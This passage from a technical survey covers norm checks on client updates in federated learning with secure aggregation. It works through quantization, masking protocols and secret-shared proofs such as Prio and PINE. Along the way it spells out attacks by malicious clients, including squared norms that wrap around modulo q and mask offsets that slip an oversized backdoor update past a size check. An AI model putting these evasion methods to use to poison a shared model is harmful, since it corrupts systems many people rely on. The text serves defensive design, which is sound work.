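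The scale determines how much detail an update keeps after rounding. Lycklama et al. and Bell et al. both trained models with 8-bit numbers that had 7 bits after the binary point, so the step size was 1/128, or about 0.0078. An update of norm 2 for the photo network has a root-mean-square entry of $2/\sqrt{273{,}000} \approx 0.0038$, about half a step. Rounding to the nearest step would turn many of its entries into zeros.

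Both groups used probabilistic quantization instead, which rounds up or down at random. A scaled entry of 0.49 becomes 1 with 49% probability and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 0.49, and the errors tend to cancel when the server adds many updates. In the tests by Lycklama and colleagues, quantization lowered accuracy from 0.61 to 0.60 for a small photo network and from 0.86 to 0.85 for the larger one.

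### Honest clients near the limit

Probabilistic rounding makes an update longer on average, which can cause an honest client to fail the check. Let $y$ be the scaled update and $x$ the rounded one, and let $f_j$ be the fractional part of entry $j$. Rounding adds $f_j(1-f_j)$ to the expected square of that entry, which is at most 1/4, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert_2^2 \;=\; \lVert y \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} f_j(1-f_j) \;\le\; \lVert y \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\ell}{4}$$

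For the photo network in the 8-bit format, an update of norm 2 has a scaled norm of 256 and a squared norm of 65,536. Rounding can increase the expected squared norm to about 133,800. In the original units, the norm rises from 2 to as much as 2.86, above every median-based limit in the table. A client that clipped its update to 2 and then rounded it, as instructed, could therefore fail a check with a limit of 2. With a scale of 32,768, the increase is less than 0.001%.

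Even with a fine scale, rounding can push an update slightly over the limit, and an exact check rejects an update that is over by one unit. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) addresses this by having the client repeat the random rounding until the result falls within a set bound. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the client needs $1/p$ attempts on average. The bound must leave some room for rounding, or the client may need very many attempts.

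A designer can leave this room by having clients clip to slightly below $B$ or by checking against a slightly higher limit. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), which describes training for Google's phone keyboard, uses a higher bound that approaches the original one as the scale increases. Raising the limit also lets malicious clients send larger updates, so a finer scale gives tighter protection because it requires a smaller increase.

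Gboard's clients apply a random rotation to the scaled update before rounding it. The rotation leaves the L2 norm unchanged but spreads any large entry across the whole vector, so the entries need fewer bits. With a million parameters and a scaled norm of 32,768, each entry is very likely to lie between −66 and 66. The method caps entries at 906 in this example, so the cap almost never changes an entry. *DMM* (2024) also clips, scales, rotates and rounds in that order, and its server reverses the rotation and the scaling after adding up the updates.

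After a rotation, an L∞ limit no longer caps the change to an individual weight, because each entry of the rotated update combines the changes to many weights. A designer who wants an L∞ limit on the weights themselves therefore has to apply it without the rotation. An L2 limit works as before, because rotation doesn't change the L2 norm.

### How a large update can look small

Arithmetic modulo a fixed number starts again at zero when it reaches that number, so a large value can appear small. Suppose a protocol works modulo 101 and a client submits the vector (1, 10). Its squared norm is

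$$1^2 + 10^2 = 101 \equiv 0 \pmod{101}$$

If the server compares this result with the squared limit, it will accept the vector for any limit, even though the true norm is about 10.05.

This wraparound is just as easy to exploit with realistic numbers. With a modulus $q$ of about $2^{64}$, an oversized vector passes only if its true norm is at least $2^{32}$, which is 131,072 times a limit of $2^{15}$. Such vectors are easy to find because every positive integer is a sum of four squares. An attacker can choose four entries whose squares add up to $q$, set the rest to zero, and submit a vector whose squared norm is zero modulo $q$. One client would probably wreck the model this way. Two colluding clients could do subtler damage by submitting huge vectors that almost cancel in the sum and leave only the backdoor they want.

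An L2 check must therefore also bound the entries or rule out overflow in some other way. If every entry is between $-b$ and $b$, the squared norm is at most $\ell b^2$ and cannot wrap around as long as

$$\ell\,b^2 < q$$

This requirement need not restrict honest clients any further, because an update whose L2 norm is at most $B$ cannot contain an entry larger than $B$. Lycklama and colleagues therefore use the L2 limit itself as the entry bound. With a million parameters and a scaled limit of $2^{15}$, the squared norm then stays below about $2^{50}$, which fits easily into a 64-bit modulus.

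The entry bound can also be far looser than the limit. Ma and colleagues require entries below $\sqrt{q/(2\ell+8)}$, where the 8 accounts for four extra numbers in their proof. With a 250-bit modulus and a million parameters, this bound is about $3 \times 10^{34}$. So a rough proof that the entries are small is enough if a precise proof covers the norm. Rothblum and colleagues test for wraparound directly instead of bounding each entry. The sections on secret shares and client proofs explain these methods.

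The sum of the updates can also overflow, even if every client is honest. If $n$ clients submit entries between $-b$ and $b$, each entry of the sum has $2nb+1$ possible values, and the modulus must be at least that large. In the Gboard example, a cap of 906 and 1,000 clients require a 21-bit modulus, whereas entries of up to 32,768 would require 26 bits. Rothblum and colleagues note that a modulus of about $2^{32}$ would be too small for 100,000 updates in their format. Each entry of the sum could take about 6.6 billion values, and $2^{32}$ is about 4.3 billion.

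### Setting the limit

A good limit is slightly above the norms of most honest updates. A much higher limit lets attackers scale up their updates, while a lower one forces honest clients to shrink theirs and slows training. Lycklama and colleagues tested limits ranging from too tight to too loose against an attacker who took part in every round and targeted common inputs.

| L2 limit | Digits | Photos |
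|---|---|---|
| Too tight, slowed training | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Fixed limit that stopped the backdoor | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 times the median, which also stopped it | 0.24–0.86 | 1.96–2.81 |
| Too loose, backdoor succeeded | 10 | 30 |

The simplest option is a fixed limit, which the operator can choose from trial runs. The right value depends on the model, the training settings and the clients' data, so a value published for one system is of little use for another. Honest updates also tend to shrink as the model converges, which makes a fixed limit looser over time. Based on the median-based limits in the table, the median norm for digits ranged from about 0.16 to 0.57, so a fixed limit of 1.0 would have been between 1.7 and 6.3 times the median, depending on the round.

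The server can also train on public data and use the norm of the resulting update as an estimate. It can repeat this every round without asking clients for any information. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the public data resembles the clients' data, and the server has to copy the clients' training settings, such as learning rate and number of passes over the data.

Alternatively, clients can report the norms of their updates, and the server can set the limit to a multiple $r$ of the median report. Setting $r = 1$ would put half the updates over the limit, so Lycklama and colleagues chose $r = 1.5$, which did not slow training. At $r = 15$, backdoor attacks had significant success. Attacks that only aimed to reduce the model's accuracy began to work at about $r = 30$, so a limit tight enough to stop backdoors should also stop these attacks. The multiplier still needs tuning,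 but it depends less on the model than a fixed limit does.

Clients don't need to prove that their reports are true, because a minority of false reports has a limited effect on the median. Suppose 8 of 30 clients are malicious and each reports a norm of one million. The average report would be over 266,000. The median is halfway between the 15th and 16th smallest reports, both from the 22 honest clients. It is higher than the honest clients' median, which lies between their 11th and 12th smallest norms, but it cannot exceed their largest norm.

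Malicious clients can also report zeros to lower the limit. The median then falls between the seventh and eighth smallest honest norms, so more honest clients have to shrink their updates, which may slow training. Once half the reports in a round are false, the attackers can make the limit as high as they like. A server that selects few clients per round should allow for the chance of drawing an unusually large number of malicious ones.

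Computing the median inside the protected computation would hide the reports, but it is slow. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that such a computation must take the same steps whatever the hidden values are, so even a single comparison has to run for as long as the worst case. Lycklama and colleagues consider it acceptable for clients to reveal their norms. The section on what the server can still learn discusses that judgement.

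Clients can report a norm only after they finish training, but they need the limit before they submit an update. The server therefore has to either add an exchange of messages to each round or set the limit from the previous round's reports. Reusing those reports saves time, but the limit lags behind if the norms change quickly.

### Rejecting and clipping

A server can either reject an oversized update or clip it. Sun and colleagues write the clipped version of an update as

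$$\mathrm{clip}(\Delta) = \frac{\Delta}{\max\!\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta \rVert_2 / B\right)}$$

With a limit of 3, an update of norm 4 shrinks to three quarters of its size and keeps its direction, while an update of norm 2 stays the same.

Whether the server rejects or clips oversized updates does not affect an attacker who stays within the limit, but it matters a great deal to honest clients. If the limit is 3 and a client's update has a norm of 3.1, rejection discards the whole update, whereas clipping shortens it by only about 3%. Clients whose data lead to large updates would lose all influence on the model if the server kept rejecting those updates.

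To clip a hidden update, the parties would have to calculate its norm and divide every entry by it without revealing the norm or the entries, which takes much more computation than comparing the norm with a limit. Practical designs therefore reject oversized updates and rely on honest clients to clip their own. Lycklama and colleagues discard any update whose proof fails and flag the client as corrupt, even if the client is honest and its clipping code is faulty.

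Clipping must come before rounding, and the client has to test the norm again afterwards. An honest client's complete procedure is:

1. Train, report the norm if the server asks for it, and obtain the limit.
2. Clip the update to the limit, less any margin for rounding.
3. Multiply by the scale, and rotate the result if the system uses rotation.
4. Round to integers, and repeat the rounding if the norm or an entry is over the integer limit.
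5. Commit to this exact vector, or split it into secret shares, and submit it.

If the average is weighted, each client also has to multiply its update by its weight before the server adds up the hidden vectors. The limit on the weighted update should then be the largest contribution any client may make to the average. This also reduces the influence of clients that overstate their number of examples.

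### The exact check

Let $\beta = \lfloor sB \rfloor$ be the limit after scaling, rounded down, and let $b$ be the largest absolute value that an entry may have. For every client $i$ that the server accepts, there must be a vector $x_i$ of $\ell$ integers such that:

1. the client contributes $x_i$ and nothing else to the sum;
2. $\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} x_{ij}^2 \le \beta^2$ over the integers, and not merely modulo $q$;
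3. $|x_{ij}| \le b$ for every entry $j$.

For a pure L2 check, the designer sets $b = \beta$, so the third condition follows from the second. A smaller $b$ adds an L∞ limit. A pure L∞ check omits the second condition. The modulus for the sum must be at least $2nb+1$. If the protocol relies on bounded entries to prevent wraparound in the norm, $\ell b^2$ must also be below $q$.

A protocol may get the answer wrong with a small probability, which its designers should state. Rothblum and colleagues give three guarantees for an error parameter $\rho$. The servers accept a valid update with probability at least $1-\rho$. They accept an oversized one with probability at most $\rho$ plus a term that shrinks as the modulus grows. For privacy, each server's view differs by at most $\rho$ from one it could have simulated without the update. Their main estimates of overhead set both the chance of accepting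 an oversized update and the privacy error to $2^{-50}$.

Some protocols also enforce the limit only approximately. Rothblum and colleagues describe an earlier protocol that might accept vectors with 50 times the intended norm, even with a tolerated error of 1%. The malicious clients' cap would then be $50mB/n$, so a designer should calculate the cap from the largest norm that the protocol might accept.

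Ma and colleagues extend the requirement from single updates to the whole round. Let $Z$ be the set of vectors that satisfy the second and third conditions. With $m$ malicious clients, the server's result must always have the form

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{honest}} x_i \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k, \qquad z_1, \dots, z_m \in Z$$

where the first sum covers the honest clients that did not drop out. Malicious clients can then choose which permitted vectors to add, but they cannot add anything larger or prevent the server from getting a result.

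## Summing masked updates with one server

How the protocol hides and adds the updates determines whether a client can pass a size check with one vector and add another to the sum. The usual starting point is the single-server protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017. Pairs of clients agree on masks that cancel in the sum, and much of the protocol deals with clients that drop out before the sum is complete.

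### One aggregation, step by step

Each pair of clients needs to share a random mask that the server doesn't know. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. A mask is as long as the update, so sending one to every other client would take too much bandwidth. Instead, the two clients agree on a short seed, and each expands it into the mask with a pseudorandom generator (PRG), a function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the seed.

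Phones usually can't contact each other directly, so the clients agree on seeds through the server, using Diffie–Hellman key agreement. One client picks a secret number $a$ and publishes $g^a$, and the other picks $b$ and publishes $g^b$. Each raises the other's public value to the power of its own secret, and both get $g^{ab}$. With $g = 5$ and arithmetic modulo 23, the secrets 3 and 5 give the public values 10 and 20, and both clients get 19. With realistically large numbers, the server can't feasibly compute the shared value from the public ones.

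If a client drops out after the others have included its masks, those masks no longer cancel. The remaining clients could tell the server the seeds they had in common with the missing client, but some of them might drop out before replying, which would require another recovery phase, and so on. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by having every client hand out secret shares of its mask key in advance.

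They use Shamir's scheme, which hides a secret in a polynomial. To share the number 39 so that any two clients can restore it, a client picks a line that has a random slope and equals 39 at zero, such as $39 + 12x$. It gives the three clients the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 51, 63 and 75. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. For a threshold of $t$ clients, the polynomial has degree $t-1$, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime.

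The full protocol has five steps, and the server gives up if fewer than $t$ clients respond to any of them.

1. Each client creates two key pairs, one for masks and one for encrypting messages to other clients. It sends both public keys to the server, which forwards them to everyone.
2. Each client $i$ draws a random seed $b_i$ for a self-mask, which it has in common with nobody. It splits $b_i$ and its secret mask key into shares, encrypts them for the other clients, and sends them through the server.
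3. Each client computes a common seed $s_{ij}$ with every client $j$ that completed step 2, and sends its masked update $y_i$.
4. The server announces whose masked updates arrived in time. If the server might be malicious, the clients sign this list and check each other's signatures.
5. For every client on the list, the others send the server their shares of its self-mask seed. For every client that completed step 2 but is missing from the list, they send their shares of its secret mask key. The server restores the seeds and keys, recomputes the leftover masks, and removes them from the sum.

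With $x_i$ for the update after rounding to integers, the masked update in step 3 is

$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{PRG}(b_i) + \sum_{j>i}\mathrm{PRG}(s_{ij}) - \sum_{j<i}\mathrm{PRG}(s_{ij}) \pmod q$$

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that truly random pairwise masks hide everything about the updates except their sum. Masks from a pseudorandom generator give the same protection against any adversary with realistic computing power.

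### An example with three clients

Suppose three clients have one-entry updates of 4, 7 and 2, and the arithmetic is modulo 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 30, clients 1 and 3 share 55, and clients 2 and 3 share 81. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Pairwise masks | Self-mask | Masked update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +30, +55 | +17 | 106 ≡ 6 |
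| 2 | 7 | −30, +81 | +64 | 122 ≡ 22 |
| 3 | 2 | −55, −81 | +39 | −95 ≡ 5 |

If everyone stays online, the server adds 6, 22 and 5 to get 33. The pairwise masks have cancelled, but the self-masks are still in the sum. The clients send their shares of the self-mask seeds, and the server uses them to restore the self-masks 17, 64 and 39, which sum to 120. Subtracting 120 from 33 gives −87, or 13 modulo 100, which is the correct total.

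Suppose client 3 drops out after step 2. The server receives only 6 and 22, which sum to 28. It subtracts the self-masks of clients 1 and 2 and gets −53, or 47. This still contains the masks 55 and 81, which client 3's masked update would have cancelled. Clients 1 and 2 therefore send their shares of client 3's secret mask key. The server restores the key, combines it with the public keys of clients 1 and 2, and recomputes both masks. It subtracts their sum, 136, from 47 and gets −89, or 11, which is the sum of the two remaining updates.

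The self-mask protects client 3's update if the client was only slow and had not dropped out. Without a self-mask, its message would have been 2 − 55 − 81 = −134, which is 66 modulo 100. If this message arrived after the server had recovered the masks 55 and 81, the server could add them back and read the update, 2. With the self-mask, the late message is 5, and adding the masks back gives 41. This is the update plus a random number that the server doesn't know, so the server learns nothing about the update.

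This protection fails if the server obtains both the mask key and the self-mask seed of the same client. An honest client never reveals its shares of both, but a malicious server could tell some clients that client 3 had dropped out and others that it was still online. The signatures in step 4 prevent this. An honest client signs only one list, while a client that colludes with the server can sign two, so $n$ clients with $c$ colluders among them can produce at most $n + c$ signatures. Two contradictory lists would need $t$ signatures each, so the attack is impossible if

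$$2t > n + c$$

With 100 clients and up to 33 colluders, the threshold has to be 67, so up to 33 clients can drop out. The clients also need a trusted way to look up each other's signing keys. Otherwise the server could impersonate all the other clients in step 2, collect every share from its target, and unmask that client's update.

### Masking with a few neighbours

A client that masks with everyone has to expand $n$ seeds to the full length $\ell$ of the update, so its work grows with $\ell n$. With 1,000 clients and a million weights, each client generates a billion random numbers per round. Dropouts add a lot of work for the server, which must recompute the masks between every missing client and every remaining one. If 100 of the 1,000 clients drop out, the server must recompute 90,000 masks of a million entries each. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes this reconstruction as a major bottleneck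 for systems with many users.

Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, reduced the work by letting each client exchange masks and shares with only a small set of neighbours. The number of neighbours grows with $\log n$, so the client's work grows with $\ell \log n$. The constant factor is large. With 10,000 clients, each needs about 300 neighbours (3% of the others), although $\log_2 10{,}000$ is only about 13. Each client still uses less than one-thirtieth as many masks as before. Having this many neighbours guarantees that each client's update is added to those of at least 5,000 others, even if 5% of the clients are corrupt and another 5% drop out.

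The sparse network of neighbours must meet some conditions that hold automatically when every client masks with every other. If the network splits into two unconnected groups, the masks cancel within each group and the server learns two separate sums. If all of a client's neighbours collude with the server, they can reveal all its pairwise masks. Choosing neighbours at random makes this unlikely. With 5% of clients corrupt, the chance that ten random neighbours are all corrupt is about one in ten trillion. Enough neighbours must also stay online to restore a missing client's key, which is one reason the protocol uses hundreds of neighbours rather than ten.

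*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) points out a weakness of this protocol against a malicious server. With 5,000 clients, 20% of them corrupt and 20% dropping out, the server could learn the sums of two subsets of clients instead of one overall sum. Each sum still covers many clients, so this doesn't expose any single update, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that the server learns only the total.

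### Masking with a short key

With 300 neighbours, a client still has to expand 301 seeds to the full length of the update before adding the results. In RLWE-SecAgg, a variant that Bell and colleagues introduced in ACORN, the client expands each seed only to a short key of a few thousand numbers, adds and subtracts these keys as before, and expands the resulting key $u_i$ to full length once. The work then grows with $\ell + \log n$, which for long updates is about the same as sending the update without protection.

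The expansion uses a public matrix $A$ and a vector of small random noise $e_i$:

$$y_i = A u_i + T e_i + x_i \pmod q$$

Here $T$ is a public number larger than any possible entry of the sum of the updates, and $q$ is much larger than $T$. Because the formula contains only additions and a fixed multiplication, the sum of the masked updates has the same form, with the sum of the keys in place of $u_i$. The server recovers the sum of the keys from the same secret shares as before, subtracts $A$ times that sum, and takes the remainder modulo $T$ to remove the noise.

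For an example with two clients and one entry, let $q = 10{,}007$, $T = 100$ and $A = 1{,}234$. Client 1 has update 4, key 3 and noise 2, so it sends 3,702 + 200 + 4 = 3,906. Client 2 has update 7, key 5 and noise −1, so it sends 6,170 − 100 + 7 = 6,077. The server adds the messages to get 9,983 and subtracts 8 × 1,234 = 9,872. This leaves 111, which is 11 modulo 100.

Without the noise, a server that could guess a few thousand entries of an update could solve a system of linear equations for the key and then read the remaining entries. With the noise, the server would have to solve the ring learning-with-errors (RLWE) problem to recover the key, which cryptographers believe is hard. Unmasking also gives the server the sum of all the noise, so clients add a second noise term to keep this from weakening the protection.

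For an update with about a million 16-bit entries and 500 clients, this masking took 130 milliseconds, compared with 1.06 seconds for the version that expands every seed to full length. The advantage disappears when a size check is added, because each client also has to prove that its noise is small. Without this proof, a client could prove that its update was 0 and still add 7 to the sum. The message 6,077 in the example also fits an update of 0 with the noise −101, since 6,170 − 10,100 = −3,930, which is 6,077 modulo 10,007. For updates with about 65,000 16-bit entries, the additional proof made proof generation about 39% slower than with ordinary masks, so Bell and colleagues concentrate on ordinary masks for their size check.

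### Protocols in use and newer designs

Single-server aggregation remains standard in practice. Ma and colleagues note in Armadillo that industry has consistently relied on it because an organisation can rarely run two truly independent servers, and an external second server adds engineering work and operational risk. New implementations still use the sparse masking protocol. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) builds it into the open framework Flower and tests it on recordings of brain activity, with up to 70 simulated healthcare institutions.

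The main drawback of pairwise masks in long training runs is that clients can't reuse their keys from one round to the next. If a client drops out, the server learns its mask key. If the client reused that key in the next round, the server could compute its pairwise masks, obtain its self-mask in the usual way, and read its update. So clients must repeat the set-up in every round. Flamingo avoids this by deriving fresh seeds from long-term keys and having a small committee of clients help the server remove the masks.

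Many newer designs also rely on a committee. In Armadillo, each client masks its update with its own short lattice key and splits that key into shares for the committee. Each committee member adds up its shares, so the server can recover the sum of the keys but no single key. Armadillo doesn't use pairwise masks, so no repair is needed if a client drops out before sending its update. An aggregation takes three rounds of communication, whereas the version of ACORN that can remove cheating clients takes between 9 and 13 with 1,000 clients. However, the committee adds a new trust assumption, because a server that colluded with enough committee members could recover individual keys.

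In *DisAgg*, Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues let a committee of clients add up the updates. In *Willow*, Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) reduce waiting by letting each contributing client send a single message whenever it is ready, without synchronising with anyone else. Keeping the number of rounds low also matters for a size check, because each exchange it adds gives honest clients another chance to drop out.

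### What the masks leave unchecked

The masking steps do not restrict the update itself. In the three-client example, client 2 could replace its update of 7 with 57 and send 72 instead of 22. The two messages look equally random to the server, but the total rises from 13 to 63. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged this problem and considered zero-knowledge proofs, but at the time a single proof would have required more resources than the entire protocol.

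This gap persists in recent work. Rajabi and Toorani have clients clip their own updates, but say their system does not protect against malicious clients, poisoning or backdoors.

Suppose the server now asks for a proof that every update is at most 10. Client 2 can prove this truthfully for the number 7 and still send 72, by subtracting 80 instead of 30 as its common mask with client 1:

$$7 - 80 + 81 + 64 = 72$$

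This is exactly the message it would send for an update of 57 with the correct masks. The server removes the masks that client 2 should have used, and the remaining 50 enters the sum. In general, let $k_i$ be the correct total of client $i$'s masks, and suppose that the client uses $k_i + d_i$ instead. After unmasking, the server gets

$$\sum_i x_i + \sum_i d_i$$

A proof about $x_i$ doesn't restrict the error $d_i$, which could be a malicious update of norm 500. A client that knows how the protocol works can therefore get past a size check that ignores the masks.

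A client can also corrupt the sum by reporting a wrong secret share. If client 2 reports 64 instead of 63 in the earlier example of Shamir's scheme, the server combines it with client 1's share of 51 and restores 38 instead of 39. In the real protocol, this number is a seed, and a seed that is off by one expands to a completely different mask, which turns the whole result into random numbers. This attack is useful for sabotage but not for planting a backdoor, and a server can often recognise the damage. *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) lists it as a general limitation of dropout-resilient protocols, which can replace missing shares but don't prevent wrong ones from corrupting the sum.

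Requiring every client to prove that it formed its masks correctly would rule out false masks. For pairwise masks, however, the proof would have to cover each key agreement and each run of the pseudorandom generator, which takes a great deal of computation. Bell and colleagues describe an earlier system, zPROBE, that included the generator in a proof but checked only a random subset of the entries to keep the computation manageable. An attacker who changes one or a few entries by a large amount is likely to escape such a check.

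Fortunately, the server doesn't need each client's mask to be correct. If one client's error is $d$ and another's is $-d$, the errors cancel and the sum is still right. Let $k$ be the total mask that the server removes. For the set $S$ of clients whose updates it adds, the server needs to know that there are vectors $x_i$ and $k_i$ with $y_i = x_i + k_i$ (modulo $q$) such that

$$x_i \text{ is within the limit for every } i \in S, \qquad \sum_{i \in S} k_i = k \pmod q$$

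Subtracting $k$ from the sum of the messages then leaves exactly the sum of the bounded updates. Each client can prove the bound on its own update, but with pairwise masks no client knows all the masks in the total, so ACORN has the clients prove the total jointly, as the section on client proofs explains. In Armadillo, each client can prove that its own mask is correct, because the mask is a linear function of only that client's short key and noise.

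## Checking the size on secret shares

With masked updates, a client can prove that one vector is small and add a different one to the sum. Secret sharing prevents this, because the parties that hold the shares check the norm on the same shares they later add up. These parties, called the verifiers, can be two or more servers or the clients themselves.

### Adding and squaring hidden numbers

Suppose two servers, A and B, compute the sum of the clients' updates. Each client splits every entry $x$ of its rounded update into two shares, $x_A$ and $x_B$, that add up to $x$ modulo a prime $q$. To save bandwidth, the client can send A a short seed instead of A's shares.

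The servers can add hidden numbers without communicating. Let $q = 101$, and suppose one client splits 7 into 62 and 46 and another splits 5 into 90 and 16. Server A adds its shares and gets 152, which is 51 modulo 101, and server B gets 62. Once they publish these totals, anyone can add them to get 113, which is 12 modulo 101, the correct sum. A client can go offline after sending its shares, and the servers don't have to correct for leftover masks.

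Multiplying a hidden number by a public one is just as easy, but squaring it is not:

$$(x_A + x_B)^2 = x_A^2 + 2x_Ax_B + x_B^2$$

Server A can compute the first term and server B the last, but the middle term needs both shares.

The client can help by supplying a random number $a$ and its square $c = a^2$, both split into shares. Each server subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of $x$ and publishes the result. The two results add up to $e = x - a$, which reveals nothing about $x$ as long as the servers use each $a$ only once. Since $x = a + e$,

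$$x^2 = c + 2ea + e^2$$

Because $e$ is public, each server can compute its share of the right-hand side by itself, and one server adds $e^2$. For $x = 7$ and $a = 20$, the servers publish shares of −13, and the result is 400 − 520 + 169 = 49. To multiply two different hidden numbers, the servers need shares of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $ab$, known as a Beaver triple.

Squaring every entry this way requires the servers to exchange messages about each one, and it lets a malicious client supply a false square. If the client sends $c = a^2 - 1000$, the servers' result for $x^2$ is also too low by 1,000.

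### Testing all the products at once

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) solved both problems for systems that collect statistics from millions of devices. Each client does all the multiplications and sends the servers a secret-shared proof that the results are right. The servers then need to multiply hidden numbers only once, however long the update is.

Let $M$ be the number of multiplications in the check, which is one per entry if the servers only want the squares. The proof works as follows:

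1. The client finds a polynomial $f$ whose value at $t$ is the first factor of multiplication $t$, and a polynomial $g$ that does the same for the second factor. It draws $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ at random.
2. It multiplies the two polynomials to get $h = f \cdot g$. The value $h(t)$ is then the product in multiplication $t$.
3. It sends each server shares of the update, of $f(0)$ and $g(0)$, of the coefficients of $h$, and of one Beaver triple.
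4. Each server evaluates its share of $h$ to get shares of all the products. It already has shares of the factors, or can compute them by addition, and it interpolates its own shares of $f$ and $g$ from them. Interpolation is a weighted sum, so the servers don't have to communicate.
5. One server picks a random number $r$. The servers use the triple to multiply $f(r)$ by $r\,g(r)$, and they publish their shares of $r\,(f(r)\,g(r) - h(r))$. If these don't add up to zero, they reject the update.
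6. They publish their shares of the check's final result, such as a value that equals 1 only for a valid update.

If the client falsified any product, $h$ differs from $f \cdot g$. Both polynomials have degree at most $2M$, so they agree at no more than $2M$ points, and comparing them at a random point $r$ almost certainly reveals the difference.

A client might also send a false triple, which shifts the test result by some constant $\alpha$. The extra factor $r$ takes care of this. The polynomial $t\,(f(t)\,g(t) - h(t))$ has no constant term, so adding $\alpha$ cannot cancel it. The sum still has at most $2M+1$ zeros, and the client has to choose $\alpha$ before it knows $r$. Therefore

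$$\Pr[\text{the servers accept a false proof}] \;\le\; \frac{2M+1}{q}$$

With a million multiplications and a 64-bit modulus, the test's error probability is about one in nine trillion. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest reducing it by using a modulus of about $2^{128}$ or repeating the test. The bound holds even for clients with unlimited computing power, because it relies on counting a polynomial's zeros rather than on a problem being hard to solve.

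### A worked check of two entries

Take the update (3, −2), a limit of 5 and $q = 101$. The client has to show that the squares add up to at most 25. A square has the same number as both factors, so one polynomial can serve as both $f$ and $g$ in this example. Suppose that the client draws $f(0) = 8$. The polynomial through 8, 3 and −2 is then $f(t) = 8 - 5t$, and

$$h(t) = (8-5t)^2 = 64 - 80t + 25t^2$$

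The two squares are $h(1) = 9$ and $h(2) = 4$. The servers choose $r = 5$ and compute the following modulo 101.

| Number | Server A's share | Server B's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, $f(0)$ | 70 | 39 | 8 |
| First entry, $f(1)$ | 60 | 44 | 3 |
| Second entry, $f(2)$ | 17 | 82 | 99 ≡ −2 |
| $f(5)$, by interpolation | 94 | 91 | 84 ≡ −17 |
| $h(5)$, from the coefficients | 75 | 12 | 87 |
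| Sum of squares, $h(1)+h(2)$ | 55 | 59 | 13 |

The servers never see the last column. They square $f(5)$ with the client's help, as described above, and get shares of 289, which is 87 modulo 101. This matches $h(5)$, so the test result is zero and they accept the products.

A malicious client might send the update (3, 13) but claim that the second square is still 4. It draws $f(0) = -7$, so $f(t) = 10t - 7$, and it submits $h(t) = 68t^2 - 7t + 49$, which equals 9 at $t = 1$ and 4 at $t = 2$ modulo 101. At $r = 5$, the square of $f(5) = 43$ is 31, but $h(5)$ is 98, so the servers reject the update. The client would have passed only if $r$ were 0 or 1, a chance of 2 in 101. The general bound on this chance for two multiplications is 5 in 101, so real systems need a large modulus.

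The servers still have to check that the hidden sum, 13, is at most 25. The client sends shares of the binary digits of 13 and of 25 − 13 = 12, five digits for each. The servers check that the two numbers add up to 25 and that the first equals the sum of squares. They also check that every digit $v$ is 0 or 1 by testing whether $v(v-1) = 0$. These ten products go into the same polynomials as the squares. A sum of 30 would fail because the second number would have to be −5, which is 96 modulo 101, and five binary digits only reach 31.

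This checks the sum of squares only modulo $q$, so a huge update can still wrap around to a small sum. Prio normally prevents this by having the client also send the binary digits of each entry, which proves that every entry is small. With a million 16-bit entries, that adds 16 million digits and 16 million multiplications, and $h$ then has about 34 million coefficients. The client sends roughly 50 million numbers in total.

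### Excluding wraparound with random sums

PINE, the protocol by Rothblum and colleagues, enforces an exact L2 limit without splitting the entries into digits. The client proves with a single range check that the sum of squares modulo $q$ is at most $\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the scaled limit. The true sum of squares is then either at most $\beta^2$ or at least $q$. With $\beta = 2^{15}$ and $q \approx 2^{64}$, these cases are so far apart that a crude test can distinguish them.

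The test adds up a random selection of the entries. For each entry, the servers draw a number $z_j$ that is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each. They send these numbers to the client and compute shares of

$$Y = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} z_j x_j \pmod q$$

which takes only additions. If the norm is at most $\beta$, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. $Y$ then lies between $-\alpha\beta$ and $\alpha\beta$ with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\alpha^2}$, which is above 99.6% for $\alpha = 2.5$. If the sum of squares has wrapped around, $Y$ lies in this range with probability at most 1/2, provided that $q$ is at least $81\alpha^2\beta^2$.

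The vector (1, 10) from the earlier wraparound example shows why. Its squared norm is 101, or 0 modulo 101. With a limit of 2 and a range from −4 to 4, it passes the test if $z_2 = 0$, because $Y$ is then −1, 0 or 1. Otherwise $Y$ lies between 9 and 11 or between −11 and −9, and the vector fails. For the same reason, a vector with one very large entry fails at least half the time. If the excess is spread over many entries, $Y$ behaves like a normally distributed number with a standard deviation of about three billion or more, so it rarely lands near zero or a multiple of $q$.

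Repeating the test many times makes the error small. By default, Rothblum and colleagues require three quarters of the tests to succeed. The vector (1, 10) would meet this threshold in 40 tests with a probability of about 0.1%. With 280 tests, by the paper's bound, the probability is below $2^{-50}$ for any wrapped vector.

An honest client occasionally fails a test. Because the servers know which entries each test selected, seeing which test failed would reveal something about the update. The client therefore attaches a hidden bit to every test, 1 if the test counts and 0 if it doesn't. The servers verify that exactly three quarters of the bits are 1 and that every test that counts is in range, without learning which tests count. A client that passes more tests than it needs sets the surplus bits to 0.

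A large modulus allows a simpler setting in which the servers require every test to succeed. If the range is about 6.3 times the limit, an honest client fails at least one of 50 tests with probability below $2^{-50}$. Fifty tests are enough because a wrapped vector passes each with probability at most 1/2. For $\beta = 2^{15}$, this setting needs a modulus of only about 42 bits.

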